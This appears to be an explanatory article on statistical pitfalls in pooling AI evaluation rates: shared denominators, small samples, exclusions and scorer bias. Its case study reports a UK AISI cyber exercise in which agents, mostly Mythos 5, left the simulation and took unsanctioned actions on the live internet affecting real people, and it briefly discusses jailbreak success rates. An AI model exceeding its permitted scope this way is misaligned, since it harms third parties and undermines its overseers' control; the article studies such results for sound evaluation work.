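# Shared Denominators and Small Samples in Pooled Model Evaluation Results

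## What does a rate in a model evaluation measure?

Evaluators test an AI model by giving it an input, letting it respond, and applying a scoring rule to the result. For earlier language models, the input was mostly a single question and the result a single answer. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, calling software tools and changing files or databases. Evaluators usually report the results as rates, such as the share of attempts in which a model finished the task, refused it, or did something it had no permission to do. They then compare those rates between models and often merge rates from several tests into one figure. Whether the merged figure means anything depends on what evaluators counted for each rate and what total they divided that count by.

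An *episode* is one complete attempt by a model at a task, with a score at the end. The literature has no standard name for it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls it a "trial" in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and other authors use "run", "rollout" or "trajectory". A *scenario* is the single task or situation that the model faces. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call the single task an "instance" and use "scenario" for a whole business setting, such as retail or banking. A *condition* is a setting that evaluators vary on purpose, such as the wording of the prompt, the available tools, whether safeguards are on, or the scaffold, which is the software that feeds the model its context and carries out its tool calls. A *cell* is all the episodes of one model in one scenario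 under one condition.

The following results are invented and reappear in later sections. Two models each went through 15 episodes, spread over two scenarios under one condition. Each entry is the number of episodes in which the model took an unsanctioned action, such as deleting a file it had no permission to touch.

| | Scenario X | Scenario Y | Episodes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 15 |
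| Model B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 12 | 15 |

Adding up each model's row gives one answer about which model misbehaves more, and comparing the models within each scenario gives the opposite answer. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The question has no answer until someone specifies what "more" refers to, and even then some of these cells may hold too few episodes to settle it.

### Why identical episodes end differently

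Everything the evaluators control stays the same within a cell, yet Model A took the unsanctioned action in only half of its episodes in scenario X. The main reason is that language models generate text partly at random. A model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Once two episodes differ by one token, the model computes every later step from different text, so the episodes can diverge further.

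Chance can still affect a model's output when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the rounding in the arithmetic, which occasionally changes which token ranks first. Batch size varies with server load, and Willison (2025) quotes work from the company Thinking Machines that identifies this variation as the primary reason nearly all hosted models give different outputs for the same input. An agent's environment adds further variation, for example through the timing of its tools.

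*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how much a rate varies between identical runs. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. Three models each attempted the full set ten times with each of two scaffolds at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 episodes in all. Depending on the configuration, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Temperature zero did not narrow the spread. At that setting, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks with the same scaffold.

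One of their cases shows the mechanism. The task was to add a method to a component of Django, a framework for building websites. Two episodes of the same model at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In one episode, the agent then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed the task, while in the other it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

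The models in that experiment were open-weight (their developers publish the trained parameters) and well short of the strongest of 2026, but newer open-weight models also give varying results across identical runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-and-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that kept to the task's rules, the typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. They describe a single run as "a draw", meaning one sample from the scores that a pairing can produce.

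### The rate and the probability behind it

A rate is the number of episodes in which an event occurred, divided by the number in which it could have occurred and would have been recorded. The second number is the *denominator*. If the event occurred in c of n episodes, the observed rate is c/n, so Model A's observed rate in scenario X is 6/12, or 50%.

That 50% describes 12 past episodes. Readers mostly want to know how likely the model is to take the action in another episode of the same kind, but nobody observes this underlying probability. Milletarì and Kundu explain that for a fixed task, agent and scoring rule, the probability is fixed but unknown, and that it stays the same when the task is repeated, while the outcomes vary randomly. The observed rate is an estimate of this probability, and the two seldom match exactly, even when nothing has gone wrong. A fair coin lands heads exactly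 six times in twelve tosses only about 23% of the time, so a model with a true probability of one half would usually show some other rate over 12 episodes.

Each scenario also has its own probability, which an average over many scenarios doesn't show. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview with a scaffold called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. They estimated that over five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% of them every time. If each task had the same result on every attempt, both figures would be 34.4%. If every task had the same 34.4% probability and the attempts were independent, the figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The estimates fall between these two cases because the agent solves some tasks almost always, others almost never, and many some of the time.

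An average rate therefore depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the model. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the attempts, the expected success rate is 35%. With equal shares it would be 50%, though the agent would be no better.

### What the number should estimate

In statistics, an *estimand* is the exact quantity that a reported number should estimate, including the population it refers to. Evaluators often leave it unstated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes two common estimands for a single accuracy score. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's chance of success averaged over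 the fixed set of questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is that chance averaged over the population that those questions represent, meaning all potential questions similar to them.

The same number may be the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. But the estimate of generalized accuracy has an extra source of uncertainty, because another set of questions from the same population would have given a somewhat different score. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of AI 800-3, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on which some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can be reliably better at these questions while the evidence that it would be better at similar ones is weak.

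Repeating the same tasks removes only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough independent attempts will determine a model's average on a given set of tasks to any desired precision. The model's performance on other tasks would still be unobserved.

To generalize from a test to a wider population, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". This is reasonable for a large bank of exam questions. It is harder to accept for many safety tests, where evaluators write a handful of scenarios by hand to provoke a particular behaviour and nobody could list the situations from which they drew them. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that deliberately selected tasks may require a different statistical model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

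The invented table can be read either way. A reader may want to know how often each model takes unsanctioned actions in X and Y themselves, and must then decide how much weight to give each scenario. Or the reader may want to know how often each model would take such actions in situations *like* X and Y. Two scenarios are weak evidence for that, however many episodes each one has.

An estimand must also specify what is being tested. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, and its score measures the two together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how well public agent benchmarks rank what they test. It uses a coefficient between 0 and 1 that is higher when more of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between the competitors rather than from the circumstances of the test. Depending on the benchmark, the coefficient ranged from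 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Results that are excellent evidence about which product to deploy can therefore be poor evidence about which model is better.

### Intervals, p-values and independence

An observed rate is only an estimate, so careful evaluators report a range with it. A *95% confidence interval* is a range produced by a procedure that would contain the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. The 95% describes the procedure, because any one interval either contains the true value or misses it, and you can't tell which from the interval alone. A wide interval means that the data fit many underlying probabilities.

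Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger and a smaller model from one family, with 156 episodes each. They counted an episode as a failure if the agent broke the task's data rules or delivered code that would not run for scoring. The larger model failed 12 times and the smaller one 6 times, giving success rates of 92.3% (95% interval 87.0% to 95.5%) and 96.2% (95% interval 91.9% to 98.2%).

The larger model failed twice as often as the smaller one. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the researchers computed a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both models had the same probability of failing. It was 0.22, which means that chance alone would produce such a gap in roughly one comparison out of five. A difference is usually considered statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The researchers concluded that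 there were too few failures to call the larger model less reliable. A p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, and a high one does not show that they are. Here it means that 156 episodes per model were not enough to distinguish a real doubling of the failure rate from luck.

Calculations of this sort usually assume *independence*. Two episodes are independent if, once the underlying probability is known, the outcome of one gives no further information about the other's. The assumption would fail if the agent found files left over from the previous episode, or if a fault in the scoring program spoiled a whole afternoon's results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran every episode in its own container, a sealed software environment, so that nothing carried over. They could not control the company hosting the model, which may change its software or the load on its servers at any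 time, but they did look for drift. In the larger model's runs, the first and second halves had the same average score to four decimal places. Repeated episodes of one scenario may be independent as evidence about that scenario and still not count as separate evidence about scenarios in general.

### Why small cells are common

Agent episodes are long, and evaluators pay for every token. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 episodes, which used 25.58 billion tokens, or over 400,000 per episode on average, and they acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early scaffold for programming agents, had already given mostly single-attempt results because running the agent "can be rather expensive".

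Evaluators also have more combinations to cover than they used to, and the number of cells multiplies with each factor they add. Four models in ten scenarios under three conditions make 120 cells, so an experiment with 360 episodes, respectable by most standards, has only three per cell. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka planned three runs per pairing when they first compared six agents on six hosted models, and moved to 52 only after they had reduced the number of pairings. Public leaderboards have even fewer episodes per cell. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of the collections that Hardy and colleagues analysed, holds 29,923 episodes from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 9 benchmarks. Some combinations are missing, and repeats of the same model on the same task with the same scaffold are rare. Multiplying each benchmark's tasks by its pairs of model and scaffold gives about 28,700 cells, or roughly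 one episode per cell.

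## When do two sets of results share a denominator?

With about one episode per cell, evaluators have to combine cells to report a stable rate. The safest cells to combine or compare are those that share a denominator, meaning that they count the same unit, give the event the same opportunity to occur, cover the same scenarios, run under the same conditions and are scored the same way. A rate over 12 episodes can share a denominator in this sense with a rate over 400, and having the same number of episodes doesn't guarantee that two rates share one.

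### What a success rate estimates

A detailed argument for this kind of matching comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. Many red teamers use a jailbreak, a way of rewording or disguising a harmful request so that the model complies with it. They report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a new jailbreak with a success rate of 65% and an older one with a rate of 40% on the same system. The new jailbreak succeeded more often in the attacks the testers ran, but the claim that it is better also covers attacks that nobody has run. For that claim, each rate is evidence about an estimand, the broader quantity it is meant to estimate, and the comparison is only as good as the match between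 the two estimands.

Their analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the first figure were survival after two years and the second survival after three, the figures would not show that the new treatment was better. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise, but the two would still measure survival over different periods.

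Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that they treat as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, which they also treat as necessary, is that comparing the two estimands would be sound evidence for the claim. An attack success probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two studies that differ on any of these may be estimating different things under the same name. The second condition, *measurement validity*, is that each observed rate accurately measures its estimand, so that the judge applies the intended definition of success and the sampled requests represent the intended range. A confidence interval cannot show that either condition holds, because it covers only the chance variation in each estimate.

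Researchers also differ in how they turn individual attempts into a rate. One group may attack each request once, while another may collect many responses to the same request and submit only the most promising one to the judge. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time. If the second group always picks a successful response when there is one, it would report about 65% for the same jailbreak that the first group reports at 10%.

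### The same unit of counting

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. Some agents went outside the simulation and took actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 of these unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 episodes run with seven models. It attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two, both in one episode, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 episodes. The other five models therefore had no episodes with unsanctioned actions.

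| | Episodes | Episodes with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Seventeen against two compares numbers of unsanctioned actions, which is useful to someone who has to deal with the consequences, as AISI did when it contacted the people and organisations affected. Of the 122 episodes in the exercise, 10 (8%) contained at least one unsanctioned action. That share depends on AISI's choice of models, and would probably have been higher if AISI had given more of the episodes to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 9 of its 43 episodes, so its estimated chance of doing so in an episode of this exercise is 21%. The matching figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 1 of 35, or 3%.

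The choice of unit barely affects the comparison between these two models. Mythos 5 had 8.5 times as many actions as GPT-5.6 Sol and about 7 times the share of affected episodes. These ratios are similar because the affected episodes of both models contained about two actions each. But a single episode can contain any number of actions. If GPT-5.6 Sol's one affected episode had contained 20, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had more actions than Mythos 5 but still a far smaller share of affected episodes.

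Analysts must also judge what counts as one action. OpenAI (2026) lists several distinct steps within the first of its model's two actions, and another analyst might have counted each step as an action. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. An episode has a clearer boundary because the evaluators start it and either they or the agent end it, so the invented table in the previous section counts episodes. Model A's result of 6 of 12 in scenario X would be the same whether it had deleted one file or forty in each of the six episodes.

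OpenAI describes its model's part as two of the 19 events. The denominator is the number of actions by all models, so the fraction depends on another company's model as much as on OpenAI's. If Mythos 5 had taken 34 actions instead of 17, OpenAI's share would have dropped from 11% to 6% with no change in GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior.

### The same opportunity for the event

On the simplest reading, all 122 of AISI's episodes belong in the denominator, since an agent could have taken an unsanctioned action in any of them and AISI would have recorded it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and after the first discovery it checked every episode with automated scans and expert review. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Those older episodes can't be added to the denominator as episodes without an unsanctioned action until they have been checked.

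The opportunity varied across the 122, however. One agent left material on a public site, and later agents found and used it. According to OpenAI, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions used something that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. That action was impossible in any episode that ended before the material appeared. OpenAI mentions no such link for the other action, so the episode might have counted even without that material. AISI also stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, and any episode it cut short had less time for something to go wrong.

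This weakens the statistical comparison between the two models. If all 78 of their episodes had been independent, a standard test of 9 in 43 against 1 in 35 would give a p-value of about 0.02, which most readers would take as good evidence of a difference. But some agents were reacting to what others had done, and the test doesn't account for that. Mythos 5 may well be more prone to this behaviour, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than the p-value suggests, and we can't tell how much weaker from the totals alone. AISI cautions that it observed few events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Its incident report attributes almost all of the behaviour to one model but doesn't discuss whether the counts support a comparison of the models.

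Anthropic later produced another figure for the same behaviour. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the company restarted the task many times from a particular point in a transcript, and that Mythos 5 took the main unsanctioned action in 83% of these replays. Three other models, tested under similar conditions, did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% and the 21% don't conflict. One is a rate over replays that begin at a moment when the action was already within reach, and the other is a rate over whole episodes, most of which may never have come to such a moment. (A rate that depends on an earlier event in this way is a conditional rate.)

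The replays give every model the same opportunity, which is an advantage over the original episodes when comparing models. However, the starting point came from an episode of Mythos 5, and the other models might seldom have reached it on their own. The replays therefore measure what each model does in that situation, but not how often it would get there.

### The same scenarios

A difference between two models' rates can come from the scenarios instead of the models. This is obvious when one model was given a harder test, but harder to notice when evaluators intended to use the same scenarios for every model and some scenarios dropped out.

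*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can investigate an advanced persistent threat, a long, multi-step intrusion into an organisation's computers. The agent searches the organisation's logs and writes a report that cites the records behind each finding. The benchmark has 56 simulated intrusions and seven conditions, which differ in the logs the agent can see. For example, one condition includes all the logs, another only those from individual computers (endpoints), and another only those from the network. Seven conditions for each of the 56 intrusions would make 392 cases, but the benchmark has 370 because some conditions don't apply to some intrusions. Averages over all the cases in two conditions may therefore cover different sets of intrusions.

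A similar problem occurs within each case. An intrusion consists of separate attacker actions, and the agent gets credit for an action if the records it cites are enough to establish that it happened. Removing logs can make some actions impossible to establish. Wang and colleagues leave those actions out of the denominator to avoid penalizing the agent for missing data, so the denominator changes from one condition to the next. Suppose ten actions can be established from the full logs and the agent establishes five, for a score of 50%. With fewer logs, four of the actions it missed become impossible to establish, and it establishes the same five. Its score is now five out of six, or 83%, although it did no better on any action.

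To correct for this, they compare two conditions only on the actions that an agent could establish under both. They also follow each action separately, because gains can offset losses in the average score. When agents went from full logs to endpoint logs, their average score fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but they no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported with full logs, even though the evidence for those actions was still available. For example, an agent might support 25 of 100 shared actions with full logs. If it then loses nine of these and gains seven others, its score drops by only two points, although it has lost more than a third of its original findings.

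Some of that turnover may come from differences between runs rather than the change of logs. Wang and colleagues ran each condition separately, and the identical runs described in the previous section also succeeded on different tasks each time. A second run with full logs would presumably have lost some findings too. In a stricter comparison, they kept only actions whose registered evidence was identical under both conditions, and the scores of all four agent frameworks still fell with endpoint logs. They acknowledge that the same evidence may still have been harder to find in those logs.

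Matching on common cases gives each pair of conditions a different set of actions. The drop from full logs to endpoint logs and the drop from full logs to network logs therefore cover different actions, so their sizes do not reliably rank endpoint logs against network logs. Matching also leaves out every action that only one condition in a pair exposes, and an organisation deciding which logs to keep may most want to know about those actions.

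The invented table contains a milder mismatch. Models A and B were tested in the same two scenarios, but 12 of A's 15 episodes were in X and 12 of B's were in Y. Their totals therefore don't match, even though their results within each scenario do.

### The same conditions

Conditions that vary by accident cause more trouble than those evaluators vary on purpose, because evaluators may not know about them. AISI's exercise used two simulated networks, an existing one and a new one. AISI found that in some episodes an error in the prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards transgressive solutions, although some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Mythos 5's 43 episodes therefore combine results from several combinations of network and prompt.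 A fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would require the counts for each network and each version of the prompt, but the incident report gives only totals for each model.

OpenAI's post also describes a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills, in which a model acted on the live internet during an exercise. Irregular had told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. AISI's agents had access by design, with no explicit instructions on how they could use it. A combined tally of models that acted outside a test would count both, although the AISI episodes are evidence about what agents do with access that nobody has told them how to use, and the model at Irregular appears to have mistaken a real website for part of the simulation.

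Whether two sets of results share a denominator also depends on when they were collected. Evaluators often compare a new model's results with those they collected for another model months earlier. In the meantime, the company hosting the models may have changed its software, or the evaluators may have updated the scoring model or one of the agent's tools. A shift in scores between batches of results for such reasons is called *batch drift*. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found no sign of drift within their runs of one model, but those runs came from a single experiment with fixed settings, and separate experiments have more opportunities to diverge.

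Suppose researchers test a base model in January and it scores 68%. In March they test the unchanged model again and it scores 61%, while a version they have trained further scores 60%. If they compared the further-trained version with the January result, the extra training would seem to have lowered the score by eight points, but seven of those points came from the change of batch.

The safest design is to measure everything in a comparison at the same time. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tests whether training small models on example answers damages their performance on hard science questions. One of its comparisons uses a "co-measured run" of the untrained base model, meaning that the base model was scored alongside the trained versions. If evaluators can't repeat everything, they can at least retest one unchanged model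 in each batch before combining the batches. A large shift in that model's score is a reason not to combine them.

The absence of a visible shift is weaker evidence. With 50 questions per batch, chance will often move a score near 65% by seven points or more, so a real drift of five points could easily go unnoticed. Subtracting the reference model's shift from every other score is also risky. For instance, if an updated scoring program grades long answers more strictly, it will lower scores more for models that tend to write long answers. Rerunning the comparison is better than correcting it, if the budget allows.

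Even error bars in the same chart can describe different things. De la Fuente and Conmy give the trained models' scores with a standard deviation over three training runs, and the base model's score with a 95% interval for the evaluation. The standard deviation shows how much the result depends on chance in training, while the interval shows how precisely the test measured a single model. They label both clearly, but comparing the lengths of the bars doesn't show which score is more reliable.

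### The same scoring

Programs and language models do much of the scoring in large evaluations. Evaluators usually justify such a scorer with one figure for its overall accuracy. That figure can be high even when the scorer makes different errors in the two groups they want to compare.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gave six models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompts. Some prompts were neutral and others pressed the model to answer, for example by insisting that the film was real. An automatic scorer labelled each response according to whether it made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. The scorer applied rules and passed ambiguous responses to a language model. Crayton then had a different language model, the rater, label a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 for each prompt.

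The scorer and the rater agreed on 266 of the 288 responses. The scorer's F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls as false alarms or misses increase, was 0.916. But among the responses that the rater judged free of unsupported claims, the scorer raised a false alarm on 1 of 38 (2.6%) under one prompt and 7 of 21 (33.3%) under another.

The effect on a comparison follows from a short calculation. For one prompt, let *p* be the true rate of unsupported claims. Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that the scorer wrongly flags, and β the false-negative rate, the share of unsupported claims that it misses. The scorer flags most of the real cases and some of the others, so

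measured rate = *p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α.

Subtracting the true rate *p* leaves the signed error *b*, which is positive if the scorer counts too many cases and negative if it counts too few:

*b* = α(1 − *p*) − β*p*.

Now take two prompts, with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and signed errors *b*₁ and *b*₂. The measured rates are *p*₁ + *b*₁ and *p*₂ + *b*₂, so the measured difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

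The bias in the comparison is the difference between the two signed errors, so it is zero when they are equal, even if both are large. High pooled accuracy does not prevent bias if the errors differ.

Crayton's counts show how large this effect can be. Under the "Spontaneous" prompt, the rater found unsupported claims in 27 of 48 responses and the scorer flagged 34, seven too many. Under "Soft cue", the rater found 10 and the scorer flagged 8, two too few. The difference between the prompts is 17 of 48 responses (35 percentage points) by the rater's labels and 26 of 48 (54 points) by the scorer's. The scorer's difference is nine responses larger because the scorer overcounted by seven under one prompt and undercounted by two under the other.

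Equal error rates under both prompts would not remove the bias either. If α and β are both 10%, true rates of 50% and 10% are measured as 50% and 18%, so a difference of 40 points shrinks to 32. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β. For any scorer that is better than guessing, this factor lies between 0 and 1, so the measured difference is too small but keeps its direction. Only unequal error rates can exaggerate a difference, reverse it, or create one where none exists.

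How often this happens in practice is less certain. Crayton could not reject the possibility that the scorer's false-positive rate was the same under all six prompts (p = 0.105), because the highest and lowest rates rest on so few responses. A second sample gives better evidence, because the scorer and the rater both labelled the responses to the same prompts, for 300 pairings of a model and a question. By the scorer's labels, telling the model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the rater's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8, so there may have been no increase. The 95% interval for the scorer's overstatement was 1.3 to 12.8 points, which excludes zero. The estimates for two other comparisons also kept their direction under the rater's labels.

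Both labels in each of these comparisons came from language models, and Crayton doesn't treat the rater as ground truth. The study shows that a conclusion can depend on the scorer, but not which scorer was right. Crayton also tried to correct one of the comparisons using the 48 responses per prompt, but the corrected difference was 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

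A scorer's accuracy is also a rate with its own denominator. The same scorer had an F1 of 0.669 instead of 0.916 on another sample of 550 responses, in which Crayton deliberately included many difficult ones. A scorer's accuracy on one set of responses therefore does not show that it will be as accurate on another.

One of the prompts allowed the model to answer hypothetically, as though the invented thing existed. A detailed description of a nonexistent city would follow that instruction, but the same description after a neutral prompt would be an unsupported claim. The scorer could apply the same rule to both and still count two different kinds of behaviour, a problem that no relabelling could solve.

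### How much matching a claim needs

If evaluators applied all five checks without exception, they could combine little beyond the episodes in a single cell, and even those may have run on servers under different loads. They could describe only one model in one scenario at a time, usually from a handful of episodes, and could never draw a general conclusion.

The checks show where two sets of results differ. Whether a difference matters depends on the claim. It does no harm if it doesn't affect the rate, or if the claim is meant to cover it. AISI's results can support some claims without any matching. One confirmed episode is enough to show that current models are capable of this behaviour, whatever the denominator. AISI itself argues that the behaviour deserves attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". An evaluator planning a similar exercise with a similar mix of models could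 also use the 10 in 122 as a rough guide to how often staff would have to step in. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the figure combines seven models.

A claim that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol would require testing both models on the same networks and with the same versions of the prompt, without letting either find what earlier agents had left behind. Even perfectly matched results wouldn't support a claim about the public's exposure to either model, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and the public can't use the models in that configuration.

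Whether a difference between two sets of results matters depends on the claim being made. A difference in scaffolds doesn't matter to a customer choosing between two finished agents, but it can undermine a claim about which model is better, as Hardy and colleagues found.

Evaluators can sometimes combine conclusions when combining counts would make no sense. De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether a model learns a behaviour more generally if its training examples also contain a reason for it. They measured three behaviours on different scales: the share of responses that put the final answer in a box, the average score for concern for animals (0 to 5, over 200 prompts), and the average score for self-preservation (1 to 10, over 36 scenarios). An average of the three would be meaningless, and the first experiment used a different base model from the other two. However, they can compare the direction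 of the effect. Training with the reason raised the share of boxed answers to questions outside mathematics from 10.3% to 94.5%, and for the other two behaviours the most explicit reasoning also gave stronger results than a version with much of it removed. This agreement makes the general claim more plausible, but it can't show how large the effect is overall. Even the evidence for the direction is imperfect, because a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised the share of boxed answers to 62.5%.

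Judging each difference by the claim gives evaluators room to cheat or to mislead themselves. Someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a reason why the convenient group was comparable and the inconvenient one wasn't. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their strictest comparison by using only the logs and the scoring rules to decide which actions to include, without considering how the agents had performed. Crayton recommends recording the outcome, the two prompts, the population and the sampling plan for every comparison, and treats a change in any of them as a reason to validate the scorer again. Such a record lets a reader check whether the evaluators changed the rules after seeing the results, though it can't prove that they chose the right matches.

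## What changes when some episodes are left out of the count?

Evaluators often remove some episodes before computing the rates, so two models' results can pass all five checks when a test begins and fail them by the end. They may remove an episode because the model refused the task, crashed its software, cheated, replied about something else, or gave an answer that the scoring program couldn't read. An *exclusion rule* determines which of these episodes they remove. The rule can distort a comparison because models usually don't trigger it equally often and in the same scenarios.

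### How an exclusion changes a comparison

Suppose evaluators run two more invented models, C and D, on the same task ten times each. Model C refuses in six episodes and takes an unsanctioned action in two of the other four. Model D never refuses and takes an unsanctioned action in three of its ten episodes.

| | Refusals | Unsanctioned actions | Rate over all episodes | Rate over non-refused episodes |
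|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 6 | 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Model D | 0 | 3 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Model C has the lower rate over all episodes but the higher rate when refused episodes are left out. The rate over all episodes estimates how often someone who assigns this task will get an unsanctioned action. The rate over non-refused episodes is a conditional rate, like the 83% from the replays of Mythos 5. It estimates how often a model takes such an action once it has gone ahead with the task, which matters more to someone supervising agents already at work.

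Neither rate shows how Model C would behave if it couldn't refuse, for instance after its developer had trained it to refuse less, because the six refusals contain no evidence about what it would have done instead. Its rate without refusals could be anywhere from 20%, if it would have behaved well in all six episodes, to 80%, if it would have misbehaved in all of them. Using the 50% as an estimate assumes that it would have misbehaved in the refused episodes as often as in the others.

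The effect of an exclusion follows a simple formula. Let *r* be the share of all episodes that contain the event, and *q* the share that the rule removes. If no removed episode contains the event, then

rate over the remaining episodes = *r* / (1 − *q*).

For Model C this is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The exclusion can change the order of two models only if their *q* differs, because an equal *q* raises both rates by the same factor. Model C starts with the lower rate and ends with the higher one because *r*<sub>C</sub>/*r*<sub>D</sub> (0.67) is greater than (1 − *q*<sub>C</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>D</sub>) (0.40).

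The formula also holds for success rates if the removed episodes would otherwise count as failures. Excluding them makes a model look more capable, whereas excluding refusals from a misbehaviour rate makes it look more dangerous.

For *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as when the government subsidises a medicine, and allowed them to decline. Out of 136 questions, Kimi K2.6 answered 84 correctly and 32 wrongly, and declined 20. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 86 correctly and 41 wrongly, and declined 9. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more accurate over all questions (63.2% against 61.8%), but Kimi K2.6 was more accurate over the questions it answered (72.4% against 67.7%). Both gaps are small enough to be chance. Still, a clinic that needs an answer every time would care more about accuracy over all questions, while one whose software passes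 declined questions to a doctor would care more about accuracy over the answered ones.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

A ranking can also depend on how invalid answers are counted. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six models on 2,492 four-option questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for interpreting a person's time of birth. An answer was invalid if it was empty, was malformed, or picked several options. The order of the top three models depended on how the count treated these answers.

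| | Invalid answers | Accuracy with invalid answers counted as wrong | Accuracy with invalid answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 4.98% | 75.56% | 79.52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.24% | 75.08% | 75.26% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.98% | 74.84% | 79.60% |

When invalid answers count as wrong, the three models score within a point of one another, and Li and Huang found no significant differences among them on the benchmark's original, longer list of questions. Leaving out invalid answers puts GLM-5.3 more than four points behind the other two. This gap matters more than the change in ranking because readers could easily mistake it for a real difference in knowledge.

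The invalid answers were also concentrated on the harder questions. Of the 306 from all six models, 258 were on questions about interpreting a particular birth chart, and every model did worse on these than on questions about the rules of Bazi. Leaving out invalid answers therefore makes the test slightly easier for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but hardly changes it for GLM-5.3. If Kimi-K3 had answered its invalid questions as accurately as its other questions of the same type, it would have scored about 79.0%, and Qwen3.8-Max about 79.2%. The easier mix accounts for only about half a point of each model's gain. But the models may have given invalid answers to questions they would have got wrong anyway, in which case these figures are too high.

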